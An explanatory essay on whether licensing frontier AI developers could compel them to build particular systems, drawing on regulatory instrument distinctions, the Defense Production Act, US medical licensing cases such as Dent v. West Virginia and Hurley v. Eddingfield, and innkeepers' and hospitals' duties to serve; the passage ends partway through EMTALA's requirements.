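# Licensing AI developers without requiring them to build particular systems

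## What a licence allows, checks and leaves to its holder

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A public authority grants it after checking that the applicant is competent or that the planned activity is safe enough. Governments license doctors, pilots, banks and the makers of medicines. Some researchers and officials have recently argued for licensing frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of the idea, in which a developer would need a government licence to release such a model widely, and possibly to develop one at all. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and probably excessive for the models of that year.

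A licence lifts a prohibition, so it does not by itself oblige anyone to act. A licensed pilot can go years without flying, and a company licensed to train a powerful model can decide not to train it. A government that wants a company to build something must attach an obligation to the licence or use another legal instrument.

### What the state may punish

The quickest way to tell regulatory instruments apart is to ask what conduct exposes someone to a penalty.

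| Instrument | What it is | What the state may punish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A prohibition that no official has power to lift | Doing the thing |
| Licence | Official permission, after a check, to do what the law otherwise forbids | Doing the thing without permission, or outside its terms |
| Certification | An official or private attestation of competence or safety; the activity stays legal without it | Claiming the title without having earned it |
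| Registration | A duty to tell the authority who one is and what one does, with no test to pass | Failing to tell |
| Design rule | A requirement that whoever builds a system build it in a prescribed way | Building it another way |
| Duty to serve | A legal obligation on someone already in business to accept customers or patients | Turning a customer away without a good reason |
| Order to build | A state command to make, alter or supply a particular system or service | Not making or supplying it |

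Refusal is punishable only under a duty to serve or an order to build, not under a licensing requirement alone. In *Parks v. State* (1902), the Indiana Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man whom a trial court had found guilty on three counts of practising without a licence under the state's medical licensing law. The same court had held in *Hurley v. Eddingfield* (1901) that a licensed doctor who refused for no reason to attend a dying patient was not liable.

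A credential's official name is an unreliable guide to how the law regulates the work. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) classifies occupational regulation by whether the law reserves the job title and whether people need the credential before they may do the work. A licence reserves both the title and the work. Certification reserves only the title, so a practitioner who loses it can keep working under another title. Under registration, anyone may use the title, but people must put their names on a list before they start work. By these tests, a "certified nurse aide" in a federally regulated nursing home holds a licence, since nobody may do the job there without the credential, yet the same document lists nursing assistants among its examples of certification.

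*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit, whatever it is called, as an agency's permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. A statute must authorise the agency to give that permission, the agency must have discretion, and a court must be able to review the decision. Permits fall between a full exemption and a full prohibition. The general permit is the lenient kind, and it lets everyone in a category go ahead unless the agency withdraws approval. Some general permits require only a notice of intent. The company tells the agency what it is about to do and proceeds unless the agency moves to stop it. The specific permit is the strict kind, and it keeps the activity illegal until the agency has examined and approved an individual application. Most people who talk about licensing AI have the specific permit in mind, though a notice-of-intent system would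 also give a regulator a chance to intervene before a release.

Licensing here requires a statute, which excludes de facto licensing. Under de facto licensing, a government controls releases through informal pressure or other powers, and developers wait for its consent although no licensing law exists. This can look the same to a company as statutory licensing, but the company may have no published standard to meet and no formal decision to challenge in court.

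### Two ways to mandate a system

"Mandating a system" can mean two things. A government can order a developer to build something, such as a model that plans military logistics. It can also set design rules for whatever the developer chooses to build, such as requiring every model above a certain capability to refuse to help design pathogens. A developer can always comply with a design rule by building nothing.

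Whether licensing would force companies to build particular systems is a question about orders to build, but it is hard to discuss without also considering design rules. An authority that checks for safety needs a standard to check against, and a specific enough standard determines much of the product's design. A licence with such a standard strongly influences which systems exist, even though it never obliges anyone to build one.

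### What a licence can cover, and how it controls

US aviation law covers most of the things a licence can cover. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may issue certificates for pilots, organisations that design aircraft, aircraft types and their production, the airworthiness of individual aircraft, airlines and airports. Despite the name, these are mostly licences, because the law forbids flying without them. A permit can also cover a single activity. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for testing and fly under special restrictions.

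Approval regulation requires a maker to get official consent before selling or releasing each product, as with new medicines. Entity-based regulation applies instead to the company and its practices. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it suits frontier AI better than rules for each model, partly because models are hard to define in law. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It performed better the more computing power it had to work on a question, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A rule that applied only above a certain size of training run would probably have missed o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what a covered company should have to do, and their argument is as compatible with simple registration as with a licence.

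Whatever the licence covers, the authority can control entry, permitted scope, renewal and discipline. A U.S. pilot's certificate shows all four. The FAA investigates whether the applicant is qualified and physically able, and must issue the certificate if so. The certificate specifies the capacity in which the holder may serve. Its terms can include an expiry date, periodic examinations and tests of physical fitness. The aviation chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* also provides for amending, suspending and revoking certificates.

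The scope of a licence can matter as much as the requirements for getting one. In material for the Senate Judiciary Committee, the labour economist Morris Kleiner pointed to dental hygienists, who are licensed but still may not perform certain tasks or open independent offices, because the law reserves the overarching work for dentists. Officials can exercise this kind of control only if they can describe the licence's scope. Nebraska's code, quoted by the National Governors Association, makes a clearly definable scope one of four conditions for choosing licensure. The others are serious potential harm to the public, practitioners whom nobody can closely supervise, and work that is not mostly in the public domain. The scope condition is awkward to apply to AI. "Training a model with more than a given amount of computing power" is definable, though arguable at the edges. "Training a model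 for weapons" is much harder to define, because a general-purpose model that writes software and interprets images may already do much of what a weapons model would do.

### Where a licence could attach in AI development

Developers build a frontier model in overlapping stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a body of text that represents nearly the entire internet. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour using worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. These stages produce the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

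The developer also tests the model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often while its own staff are already using it. Deployment means making a trained model available to users inside or outside the company, so it begins with internal use, before the public launch. The developer then normally releases the model by selling or giving access over the internet while keeping the weights on machines it controls. Some developers also publish the weights.

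A licence could be required at any of these stages. Before training, there is no model to examine, so the authority can look only at the company and its plans. The requirements Anderljung and colleagues suggest for this stage fit that limit: security good enough to protect the model from theft, registers of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. A licence for release lets examiners test a finished model, but it comes late. Anderljung and colleagues point out that someone may steal or leak a model before then, that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment, and that a company may never release some models, using them instead to make other products it sells.

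Besides experimental aircraft, they cite another precedent for control at the development stage, the US Federal Select Agent Program. Under it, most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections. Although this is called registration, it is closer to a licence because registrants must pass a security assessment.

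Publishing a model's weights probably calls for a separate decision. An authority that regrets licensing an online service can suspend the licence and have the company switch the service off. It has no comparable remedy once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, so renewal and discipline lose most of their effect and the authority must rely almost entirely on the check at entry.

### A company declines to train a weapons model

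Suppose a company has the staff, chips and data to train a model for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time, but declines to do so. Its obligations to the state depend on the regime it operates under.

A company that refuses to build such a model complies with a ban on it. It also complies with a licensing regime, because it need not apply for a licence or use one it already holds. Its refusal may annoy officials, but they can charge it with a breach only if it trains the model without permission or outside the permitted scope.

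Under a duty to serve, what a company owes the defence ministry would depend on what it already sells. If it offers the public access to a general-purpose model, it might have to accept the ministry as a customer on its usual terms. It would not have to train a new model, just as an innkeeper who must take in travellers need not add a wing for them. The harder dispute would be over the existing model if the company's usual terms prohibit use in weapons. Someone would have to decide whether that prohibition is a legitimate term of business or a disguised refusal to serve.

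An order to build requires the company to produce the model and makes refusal an offence. The closest equivalent in US law is Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* authorises the President to require "any person he finds to be capable" to accept and perform contracts for national defence ahead of other work. That wording appears to cover the company, which is assumed to be capable of building the model.

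The rules that implement the Act are narrower. FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, tells businesses that they must accept these priority orders if they normally sell the item and can meet the delivery terms. The Commerce Department's rule, as published by FEMA, allows a supplier to reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a company may also refuse to supply an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept priority orders up to the quantity or share of its production that it sold in that time, whichever is greater.

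These rules would seem to protect an AI developer from having to supply a model it has only used internally, but to give it much less protection for a model already on the market. The words "item" and "service" do not make clear whether a weapons version of a marketed model is a new item, which the company may decline to supply, or the old item with modifications. The power to make a company supply what it already sells therefore has a stronger legal basis than any power to make it build what it has never sold, though Commerce could try to use the phrase "unless otherwise directed" to require such work.

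A legal ban takes precedence over a priority order. The Transportation Department's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids a person from accepting a priority order that federal law prohibits them from fulfilling. By the same logic, a developer without a legally required licence would have to turn down the order until it obtained the licence.

Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years and add conditions for the use of Title I. The Straits Times reported that President Trump invoked part of the Act on October 22 to finance oil production, so at least some of it was in use after September 30. But a memo about oil financing is weak evidence of whether Title I was still in force.

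### How a condition turns permission into compulsion

A licence condition is an obligation that the holder must accept to get or keep the licence. Agencies routinely attach conditions, and Biber and Ruhl mention demands for information and standards of performance. The underlying power is to forbid an activity by statute and then allow it on terms that an agency chooses. The legal scholar Richard Epstein described this power as enormous, and Ruhl and Biber (2014) called that description accurate in the original version of *The Permit Power Revisited*.

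The legislature could forbid all frontier training without a licence, and the agency could grant licences on condition that holders adapt their models for the armed forces on request. The company that declined would then be under no direct order to build a weapons model. But if it refused a request, it would breach the condition, and the agency could suspend or revoke the licence on which its whole business depends. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets the general procedures for federal agencies, counts conditioning and modifying a licence as part of licensing, and lists suspension and revocation among an agency's sanctions. The company would formally keep a choice, because it could give up the licence and stop training frontier models.

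How real that choice is depends mainly on how much the law prohibits. If it forbids only the unlicensed training of weapons models, a company that does not want to make them never applies, and the condition does not affect it. If it forbids all unlicensed frontier training, the same condition works much like an order to build, because a company that refuses must close. Timing also matters, because a company that learns of the condition before it enters the business can stay out with little loss, while one that first meets it at renewal, after spending billions of dollars on data centres, has far more to lose by leaving.

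Many licence conditions do not compel anyone to build. The security measures and risk assessments that Anderljung and colleagues suggest govern how a company trains models, and a company that abandons a training run has no further run to secure or assess. A condition to supply the armed forces, however, dictates what the company must produce, so cancelling the project would breach the licence. As an intermediate condition, an agency might require a licensed developer to offer its existing models to every lawful customer, including the government. The developer would then have a duty to serve, but would not have to train anything new.

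## Medical licensing in the United States, 1870 to 1920

In 1870 almost anyone in the United States could set up as a doctor. By 1915 nearly every state required both a medical diploma and a pass in an official examination. During those years the courts settled how much a state may require of people before letting them work, and whether a licence holder has to use the licence. Both matters are relevant to any licensing scheme.

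### The open market and the first laws

Where no statute applied, the common law let anyone practise medicine, though Hutchins (1909), in *Characteristics and Constitutionality of Medical Legislation*, notes that they owed patients the skill and diligence of a similarly placed doctor. In *The Early Development of Medical Licensing Laws in the United States, 1875-1900*, the historian Hamowy cites an 1860 census figure of more than 55,000 physicians, or 175 for every 100,000 people, which he thinks was almost certainly the highest ratio in the world. Most of them had learned as apprentices, and patients left between half and two-thirds of their bills unpaid at any given time, according to *Tell Me Mohr*, an excerpt from the historian Mohr's book *Licensed to Practice*.

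Most doctors were "regulars", who traced their methods to Greek and Roman medicine and had long relied on bleeding, purging and mercury compounds. Their main organised rivals were the homeopaths and the eclectics. Homeopaths gave minute doses of substances that would produce the patient's symptoms in a healthy person. Eclectics used whatever seemed to work but rejected toxic mineral drugs in favour of herbs.

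Regular physicians had asked state legislatures for licensing laws since the early decades of the republic, with little success. By 1830 several states had let medical societies issue licences, but people could still practise without one, and the only legal advantage of a licence was the right to sue for fees. This was in effect certification, and most of those states later repealed it. England adopted a similar system in 1858. According to Hutchins, the English acts apparently let an unregistered person treat patients, but not use the title of a licensed physician, recover fees in court or give a valid death certificate.

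Mohr thinks legislators refused mainly because they had no objective basis for choosing between the rival systems, though some regulars blamed popular hostility to monopolies and educated elites. Regulars could not show that their patients did better, and homeopaths had the better record in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s. As late as 1881, the regulars' national body, the American Medical Association (AMA), still formally endorsed therapeutic bleeding.

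According to Sandvick's *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915* (2008), no single medical advance changed legislators' minds after the Civil War. Licensing laws passed where regular doctors stopped fighting the homeopaths and eclectics and lobbied alongside them. The regulars also got better at politics. The AMA resolved in 1867 to press for state examining boards. Hamowy recounts that in Alabama, the doctor Jerome Cochran rebuilt the state medical association in 1873 and helped elect doctors to near-majorities in both houses of the legislature. The legislature then gave the association control of public health and, in 1877, of entry to the profession. Oregon's medical society, after repeated defeats, paid a legislator $200 to introduce and promote the bill that passed in 1889.

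Many of the early statutes were called registration laws, but they usually required a diploma, which made them weak licensing laws. The official who looked at the diploma was often a county clerk. Sandvick describes a New Jersey clerk who registered a man on the basis of a Russian document the clerk could not read. Ohio courts presumed that an accused practitioner had a diploma, and prosecutors found it impossible to prove otherwise.

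An 1877 Illinois act let a state board of health decide which medical colleges were "in good standing". Graduates of those colleges received a licence automatically, while everyone else had to pass an examination or show ten years of practice in the state. About 7,400 people were practising medicine in Illinois when the law took effect, and fewer than half were graduates. Ten years later there were 6,135, and 89 percent were graduates.

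### West Virginia's law and Dr Dent

West Virginia's statute of 1882 opened with the words "The following persons, and no others". It then gave three ways to obtain a certificate from the State Board of Health:

- A graduate of a "reputable" medical college, in whichever system of medicine the applicant followed, could present the diploma.
- Someone who had practised continuously in the state for the ten years before March 8, 1881 could file an affidavit.
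- Anyone else could take an examination before the board, or before its two members for the applicant's congressional district and, where there was one, a physician from the county's board of health.

Practising without a certificate was a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500, one to twelve months in jail, or both. The only exception was for a doctor from another state who came to treat a particular case.

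Mohr calls this the first genuinely restrictive medical licensing law that a state put into effect. Illinois arguably had one earlier, but in 1885 an appellate court held that the Illinois board could not revoke a graduate's licence once it had issued one. The legislature had to pass a new act two years later.

Dent had practised in the town of Newburg since 1876 and made a good living at it. He took his diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati to the two board members for his district. After some time they returned it, saying that the college was not "reputable" as the board defined the word, so he could not use the first route. He could not use the second either, because he had practised for only six years when the act passed. He could still have taken the examination, which was the third route, but he never did. He carried on seeing patients and was indicted for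 it in June 1882. The two sides agreed on the facts, including that a ban would take away his only means of supporting his family. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $50.

On appeal, Dent did not deny breaking the statute but argued that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In a brief that Hutchins quotes, his lawyer argued that Dent's practice was his property, and that making him ask an arbitrary board for permission to continue it was no more just than making a man ask such a board for permission to enjoy his own house.

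The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Field accepted much of Dent's premise, writing that every citizen has a right to follow any lawful calling and that a person's interest in a profession is often valuable and cannot be taken arbitrarily. But he wrote that a state does not act arbitrarily when it stops someone from practising who has failed to meet conditions imposed to protect the public from ignorance, incapacity and fraud. Medicine was a strong case for such conditions because almost everyone may need a doctor, but few people can judge a doctor's skill, so they have to rely on the licence.

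Field then wrote that the conditions themselves must be "appropriate to the calling or profession, and attainable by reasonable study or application". Conditions that meet this test cannot be challenged as too strict or too difficult. He contrasted West Virginia's conditions with those the Court had struck down in two cases that arose from the Civil War, *Cummings v. Missouri* and *Ex parte Garland*. Missouri had required clergymen, among others, to swear that they had never done or said certain disloyal things, and Congress had required a similar oath of lawyers in the federal courts. Those oaths punished past conduct that had no connection with fitness to preach or practise law, whereas West Virginia's conditions concerned medical knowledge.

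Field also reasoned that the state could keep adding requirements as medicine advanced, so that people already in practice would have to learn what was new. He expected the state's courts to provide a remedy if a board refused a certificate unfairly, but Dent could not claim unfairness because he had not taken the examination.

Legislatures can easily pass this test. A requirement must relate to the work and be attainable for applicants, but the state mostly judges for itself whether the requirement is necessary. West Virginia did not have to show that patients of certified doctors recovered more often, which regulars had been unable to prove. The attainability condition does limit states somewhat. Holt (1931), in *Need for Administrative Discretion in the Regulation of the Practice of Medicine*, cites an Idaho decision of 1923 about a chiropodist, who treated only the hands and feet. The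 state could require him to have a licence but not a physician's full education, because that would abolish chiropody as a separate occupation.

### A licensed doctor refuses to go

On April 4, 1901, the Indiana Supreme Court decided *Hurley v. Eddingfield*, which concerned a licensed man who refused to practise on a particular day. *Dent* had concerned a man who wanted to practise but could not get a licence.

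Eddingfield was a licensed general practitioner at Mace, in Montgomery County, and had been the dead man's family physician. When the man became dangerously ill, he sent a messenger, who told Eddingfield how sick the man was, offered the fee, and explained that no other physician could come in time and that the patient was relying on him. Eddingfield had no other patients who needed him at the time, but he refused to go, for no reason, and the man died. Hurley, acting for the estate, sued for $10,000.

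No court ever tried these facts. Eddingfield filed a demurrer, a plea that the law provides no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. The trial court and the Indiana Supreme Court both agreed with him. Judge Baker described the alleged wrong as a refusal to enter into a contract of employment. Hurley's lawyers did not contend that doctors had a duty to treat all comers before Indiana regulated medicine, so the duty would have to come from the licensing act. The act provided for a board of examiners, standards of qualification, examinations, licences for those who qualified, and penalties for practising without a licence. Baker concluded that it was "a preventive, not a compulsive, measure". The state does not require a licensee to practise at all, or on terms the licensee does not accept, and the licensee makes no promise to do so. The lawyers had compared doctors to innkeepers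 and common carriers, whom the law obliges to serve the public. Baker dismissed the comparison as "beside the mark" without saying why.

The opinion is short and easy to read too much into. Baker was interpreting a statute that did not mention any duty to treat. He did not hold that a legislature lacked the power to impose one, and later laws did so in some settings. Because Hurley's side complained of a refusal to take on an engagement, the opinion does not consider whether a family physician might already owe something to a patient he has treated for years.

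### Neutrality between rival systems

The early statutes used "school of medicine" to mean both a college and a system of doctrine, such as homeopathy. Legislators worried that whichever group of practitioners controlled licensing would use it to put the others out of business, and they tried several ways to prevent this.

West Virginia's diploma clause required a degree from a reputable college in the applicant's own system of medicine, so an eclectic did not need a diploma from a regular college. The clause did not help Dent, because the board decided which colleges were reputable and rejected his eclectic college. Illinois had a similar arrangement, but its board tried to write standards that did not depend on doctrine, such as how long students had to attend lectures.

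Article XVI, section 31 of the Texas constitution declared that "no preference shall ever be given by law to any school of medicine". The provision nullified an earlier state statute, and in 1876 the legislature passed a new one that required no degree but made every new practitioner pass an examination. According to Hamowy, the examiners could not ask about the choice of treatments, on which the schools disagreed most. The state medical society told legislators that the examination would be a uniform test for everyone, but its members privately hoped that only regular physicians would pass. Some districts then appointed homeopaths as examiners. The AMA's code of ethics forbade regulars to deal with homeopaths professionally, so the regulars refused to serve, and the law fell into disuse.

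Other states, including California from 1878, let each group examine its own people. Kansas followed in 1879 with three boards, one appointed by each group's medical society. An applicant whom one board had declared incompetent could apply to another. The Kansas courts soon struck the law down on the ground that the state could not hand its licensing power to a private corporation. That objection would presumably apply to any scheme in which an industry body issues the licences.

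The most common solution was a single board with seats reserved for different systems of medicine. Hutchins found that by 1909 Michigan had a board of ten, with five regulars, two homeopaths, two eclectics and one member from a smaller botanical group. Indiana allowed no group a majority and guaranteed a seat to each of the four largest. Separate boards survived in several places, including Pennsylvania and New Hampshire. Eleven states, including West Virginia, had no provision for representing different systems.

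All of these arrangements protected groups already organised when the laws passed, and newer or weaker groups had a harder time. Sandvick argues that earlier historians overstated the fight between regulars and their established rivals. Once both had places on the boards, they shared an interest in prosecuting everybody else, including midwives, osteopaths, opticians, magnetic healers and Christian Scientists.

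Holt describes the trouble courts had with osteopathy, which treats illness largely by manipulating the body. Judges repeatedly said that medical laws must not prefer one system over another. Yet some courts required osteopaths to pass the general examination, even if every examiner belonged to a rival system and the questions covered drugs that osteopaths did not use. These courts said that an osteopath who passed could practise however he liked. Holt thought this freedom was worth little, since a practitioner who used an unrecognised method risked a manslaughter charge if the patient died. Other courts held that a law about "medicine" did not cover osteopaths, which left no check on their competence. Holt concluded that courts should stop pretending a state could regulate healing without preferring some methods to others.

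In 1888, Justices Campbell and Morse of Michigan dissented in *People v. Phippin*, objecting to a law that admitted only college graduates to medical practice. Many colleges were poor and some were frauds, they wrote, so the law could admit a quack with a bogus certificate and exclude an experienced practitioner. They said it would also shut out people with new or peculiar views altogether, and they thought an examination would be much fairer than a diploma.

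### How the approved college became the gate

States adopted examinations, but most kept the diploma requirement as well. In West Virginia in 1882, a man whose diploma was rejected could still sit the examination, and Justice Field relied on that in finding the law fair. But where a state required both, as Florida was the first to do in 1889, a man with a rejected diploma could not get a licence however much he knew. By 1915, on Hamowy's count, only Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico did not require both from every applicant, and all but six of the fifty-one jurisdictions had empowered their boards to reject diplomas from colleges they considered substandard.

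The power to decide who could practise therefore moved towards whoever graded the medical colleges. The Illinois board published minimum requirements for colleges in 1880 and began enforcing them in 1883. By 1887 seven states judged colleges in this way. Sandvick says this was enough to make most colleges in the country comply, since few could risk turning out graduates who could not work in those states.

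Oregon copied the Illinois standard, and its first challenger was a regular physician, William Barmore, a graduate of the University of Cincinnati. The board found that when he graduated the college had required only two terms of lectures instead of three. Barmore's lawyers mocked a "Board of wiseacres" that could downgrade a leading institution by fiat. Oregon still allowed such graduates to take an examination, and Barmore scored 15 percent, when the pass mark was 75. His score suggests that the board's objection to his diploma was not mere pedantry.

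The AMA created a Council on Medical Education in 1904 and began to classify colleges in 1906. The AMA was a private association and could not close a college or refuse anyone a licence, but state boards could adopt its ratings. The council also encouraged the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching to commission an outside survey. The foundation chose Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical degree, who visited the medical schools of the two countries covered in *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910). He found many that had hardly any laboratories, no access to a hospital, and no entry requirement beyond the fee. He wanted far fewer schools, attached to universities, that taught laboratory science and admitted students only after two years of college. He rejected neutrality between systems of medicine. In his view a treatment either had scientific support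 or did not, so a separate homeopathic or eclectic school had no reason to exist.

The number of medical schools rose from 65 in 1860 to 100 in 1880 and 160 in 1900. The AMA counted about 130 in the year of Flexner's report and about 85 in 1920. The decline began before the report was published. The boards' rules and the AMA's grading probably started it, and the report probably sped it up by adding bad publicity and steering donors' money to the schools Flexner praised. According to Hamowy, the schools produced only 60 percent as many new physicians in 1923 as in 1904.

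The new requirements kept out some unfit practitioners, but they also excluded applicants who could not afford two years of college followed by four of medical school, or who had relied on night classes while they worked. Of the 22 homeopathic and nine eclectic schools open in 1900, only a few lasted into the 1920s. Black students lost most of the places open to them. Of the seven medical schools for Black students in 1910, Flexner thought only Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville were worth developing. The other five had closed by the mid-1920s, when most other medical schools admitted few or no Black applicants.

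### Public protection and professional self-interest

Hamowy, writing in a libertarian journal, sees the whole campaign as an effort to restrict competition, and his evidence is largely what doctors told each other. Stanford Chaillé, a professor of physiology, wrote that higher educational requirements would mean "fewer doctors and larger profits for the diminished number". The president of a Detroit medical society estimated that the Illinois law had kept 3,000 competitors out of practice and, at $2,500 a year each, had "saved" the remaining doctors $67.5 million in nine years. An AMA committee drafted a model law that would have required people to pass an examination before studying medicine, and the subjects included algebra, civil history and a foreign language. The committee dropped that provision from its next draft. It would be hard to defend under the test in *Dent*, which requires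 qualifications to be appropriate to the calling.

The public also had good reason to fear fraudulent doctors. Sandvick tells of a barber who obtained the diploma of a dead German doctor, used it to get an Illinois licence, and killed a woman and her child during a botched delivery. In New York in 1893, a man sold medical degrees for $50 from his hotel room. The Illinois board reported that applicants had sent in as many as 400 bogus diplomas. Patients could not have detected most of this fraud themselves, which was Field's argument for requiring licences.

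Sandvick considers Hamowy's account ideological and thinks doctors had both motives at once. That seems right, and Hamowy himself accepts that many of them at least partly believed they were serving the public. But we can't tell from doctors' motives whether patients benefited. In Illinois, the share of graduates among doctors rose, but the figures don't measure whether the sick recovered more often. Judging how licensing affected quality and price requires a different kind of evidence.

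In its first ten years, the Illinois board received more than 2,000 complaints but revoked only 41 licences, six of which it later restored. This was partly because the board had little money and few staff, and because it found that many complaints came from doctors trying to injure their competitors. Over the same period, nearly 2,000 unqualified practitioners left the state. The law protected the public almost entirely by controlling who could enter the profession, which was also the part of the law that did most for the incomes of doctors already in it.

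## When licensed practitioners must serve, from common carriers to emergency rooms

The Indiana Supreme Court held in *Hurley* that a medical licence does not oblige a doctor to treat anyone. Other rules limit a practitioner's freedom to refuse, and some are centuries older than medical licensing. Most apply because of the business someone runs, a relationship they have already entered or public money they accept. One of the oldest applied to English innkeepers, who did not need a licence.

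### The innkeeper's duty

Under Roman law, innkeepers had to compensate guests for stolen goods even when the thief was unknown. They could refuse any guest, and Justinian's *Digest* used that freedom to justify the heavy liability. English law came to impose a similar liability but took away the freedom to refuse guests. Bogen (1996), in *The Innkeeper's Tale*, shows that this happened slowly and almost by accident.

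In 1460 two English judges disagreed about whether an innkeeper had to give a traveller a room. The question came up in a case about a man who said he had been sent to Rome to obtain a papal decree. Judge Moyle thought a traveller who was turned away could sue, and Chief Justice Prisot thought the innkeeper was free to refuse. Lawyers discussed the question for another century, but Bogen found no case in which a traveller sued over a refusal. A lawsuit would not have provided a bed that night, and the damages would have fallen below the forty-shilling minimum for the royal courts.

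The duty first mattered in practice in a dispute over a guest's lost goods. In *White's Case* (1558), an innkeeper told a traveller that the inn was full, and the traveller insisted on squeezing in with the other guests. The court ruled that the traveller had to bear his own loss, but could have sued if the innkeeper had lied about being full. Bogen thinks the duty served to preserve innkeepers' liability for lost goods, because an innkeeper who could refuse anyone could make every guest give up the right to compensation before letting them in.

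In 1623 the English authorities prosecuted four people for setting up inns, alleging that the inns were a public nuisance. The judges concluded that nobody needed a licence to open an inn, and they all agreed that an innkeeper with room had to accept travellers. Justice Chamberlaine said that a person took on this duty by putting up a sign and lodging travellers, and could end it by taking down the sign and leaving the business. Dr Eddingfield, by contrast, had a licence but no duty to serve.

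The law review comment *Innkeeper's Right to Exclude or Eject Guests* (1938) sets out the limits of an innkeeper's duty to serve. He could refuse people who were not travellers, would not pay in advance, or were so dirty that they would disturb other guests. He could not avoid the duty by charging a prohibitive price. Once his rooms were full, he had met his duty and did not have to add more. Railways that operated under special franchises, however, had to expand their facilities as a community's demand grew. This is one of the few cases in which a state's permission brought a duty to build, and it came with privileges that ordinary businesses did not have.

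### Monopoly, public profession and need

Common carriers, businesses that transport goods or passengers for anyone who pays, had a similar duty to serve. Lawyers have never agreed on why these trades had this duty when most others did not.

In 1903 the legal scholar Bruce Wyman argued that the duty to serve was a response to monopoly, since a traveller who reached the only inn in town had to accept its terms. Bogen thinks the history contradicts this. The judges who discussed inns in the 1620s worried that there were too many of them, and the law did not oblige a carpenter to work for everyone even if he was the only one in a small town.

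The 1938 comment prefers the theory that people who hold themselves out as ready to serve everybody must do so. Bogen calls this a tautology, because inviting the public to ask for a service is not a promise that everyone who asks will get it. The theory also covers far too many businesses. In a 1793 decision that Public Discourse (2022) quotes, the Court of King's Bench said that no law compelled ordinary business owners, unlike a "common carrier, porter, and ferryman", to take on work. The 1938 comment concedes that holding out lost its special significance once most trades served the general public.

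The remaining explanation for the duty to serve is urgent need. In 1691 Justice Eyre wrote that inns were "of necessity", although Bogen thinks he misread an earlier case that called one particular inn necessary. Need may not explain how the duty began, but it helps explain why the duty survived for innkeepers and carriers, on whom trade and travel depended. Need also influenced later American law. According to EBSCO's *Common carriers*, the U.S. Supreme Court brought the distinction between ordinary and public businesses into constitutional law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain elevators and railways.

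A frontier AI developer's duty to serve would depend on which of these theories applied. A company that sells access to anyone with a credit card holds itself out to the public, but whether it has a monopoly or its customers have an urgent need depends on how easily they can switch to a rival's model. A legislature could impose a duty to serve under any of the theories without licensing anyone first.

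### Why doctors could refuse

According to the 1938 comment, English law once required the "common surgeon" to serve all comers, but that duty became obsolete while the innkeeper's survived.

This difference may exist because treatment is personal work that can go on for months, while an innkeeper supplies a room and can send the guest away in the morning. Courts have long been reluctant to order anyone to perform personal services, but this explanation is a guess about what judges were thinking. The usual explanations account for the difference less well. A general practitioner offers his services to the public as openly as an innkeeper does, he may be the only doctor within reach, and a dying man needs a doctor more than a tired traveller needs a bed.

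In *Health Law*, a set of teaching materials, Pope (2018) explains that a doctor who accepts a patient takes on several duties, including a duty not to abandon the patient. The doctor can usually end the relationship but must give the patient reasonable notice and time to find someone else. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation is liable because he accepted the patient, not because he holds a licence.

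The medical profession's own ethics are much the same. *Duty to Treat* (Parsi, 2007) quotes Principle VI of the AMA's code, which leaves physicians "free to choose whom to serve" except in emergencies. The code is a private association's statement of ethics, so the emergency exception did not by itself give patients a legal right to treatment.

### Emergency rooms and Medicare money

In the early 1980s many American hospitals sent uninsured patients elsewhere, a practice known as "dumping". Johnson (2026) reports in *A Brief Policy History of the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor* that emergency room transfers in Dallas rose from 70 a month in 1982 to more than 200 in 1983. Johnson, who worked on the issue at the time, helped conduct a survey that recorded hospitals turning away women in labour, some of whom gave birth in the parking lot. Texas passed the first state law against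 dumping in 1985, and Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA) the next year.

EMTALA applies to hospitals that have an emergency department and an agreement to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The text, published as the Social Security Administration's *Examination and Treatment for Emergency Medical Conditions and Women in Labor*, requires the following:

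- If someone comes to the emergency department and asks for treatment, the hospital must examine them to find out whether they have an emergency condition. It may not delay this to ask about insurance.
- If they do, the hospital must treat them until they are stable, using the staff and facilities it has, or arrange a proper transfer.
- It may transfer an unstable patient only if the patient asks in writing or a medical professional certifies that the benefits outweigh the risks. The receiving hospital must have room and agree to take the patient.
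- A hospital with specialised facilities, such as a burn unit, must accept patients who need them if it has the capacity.

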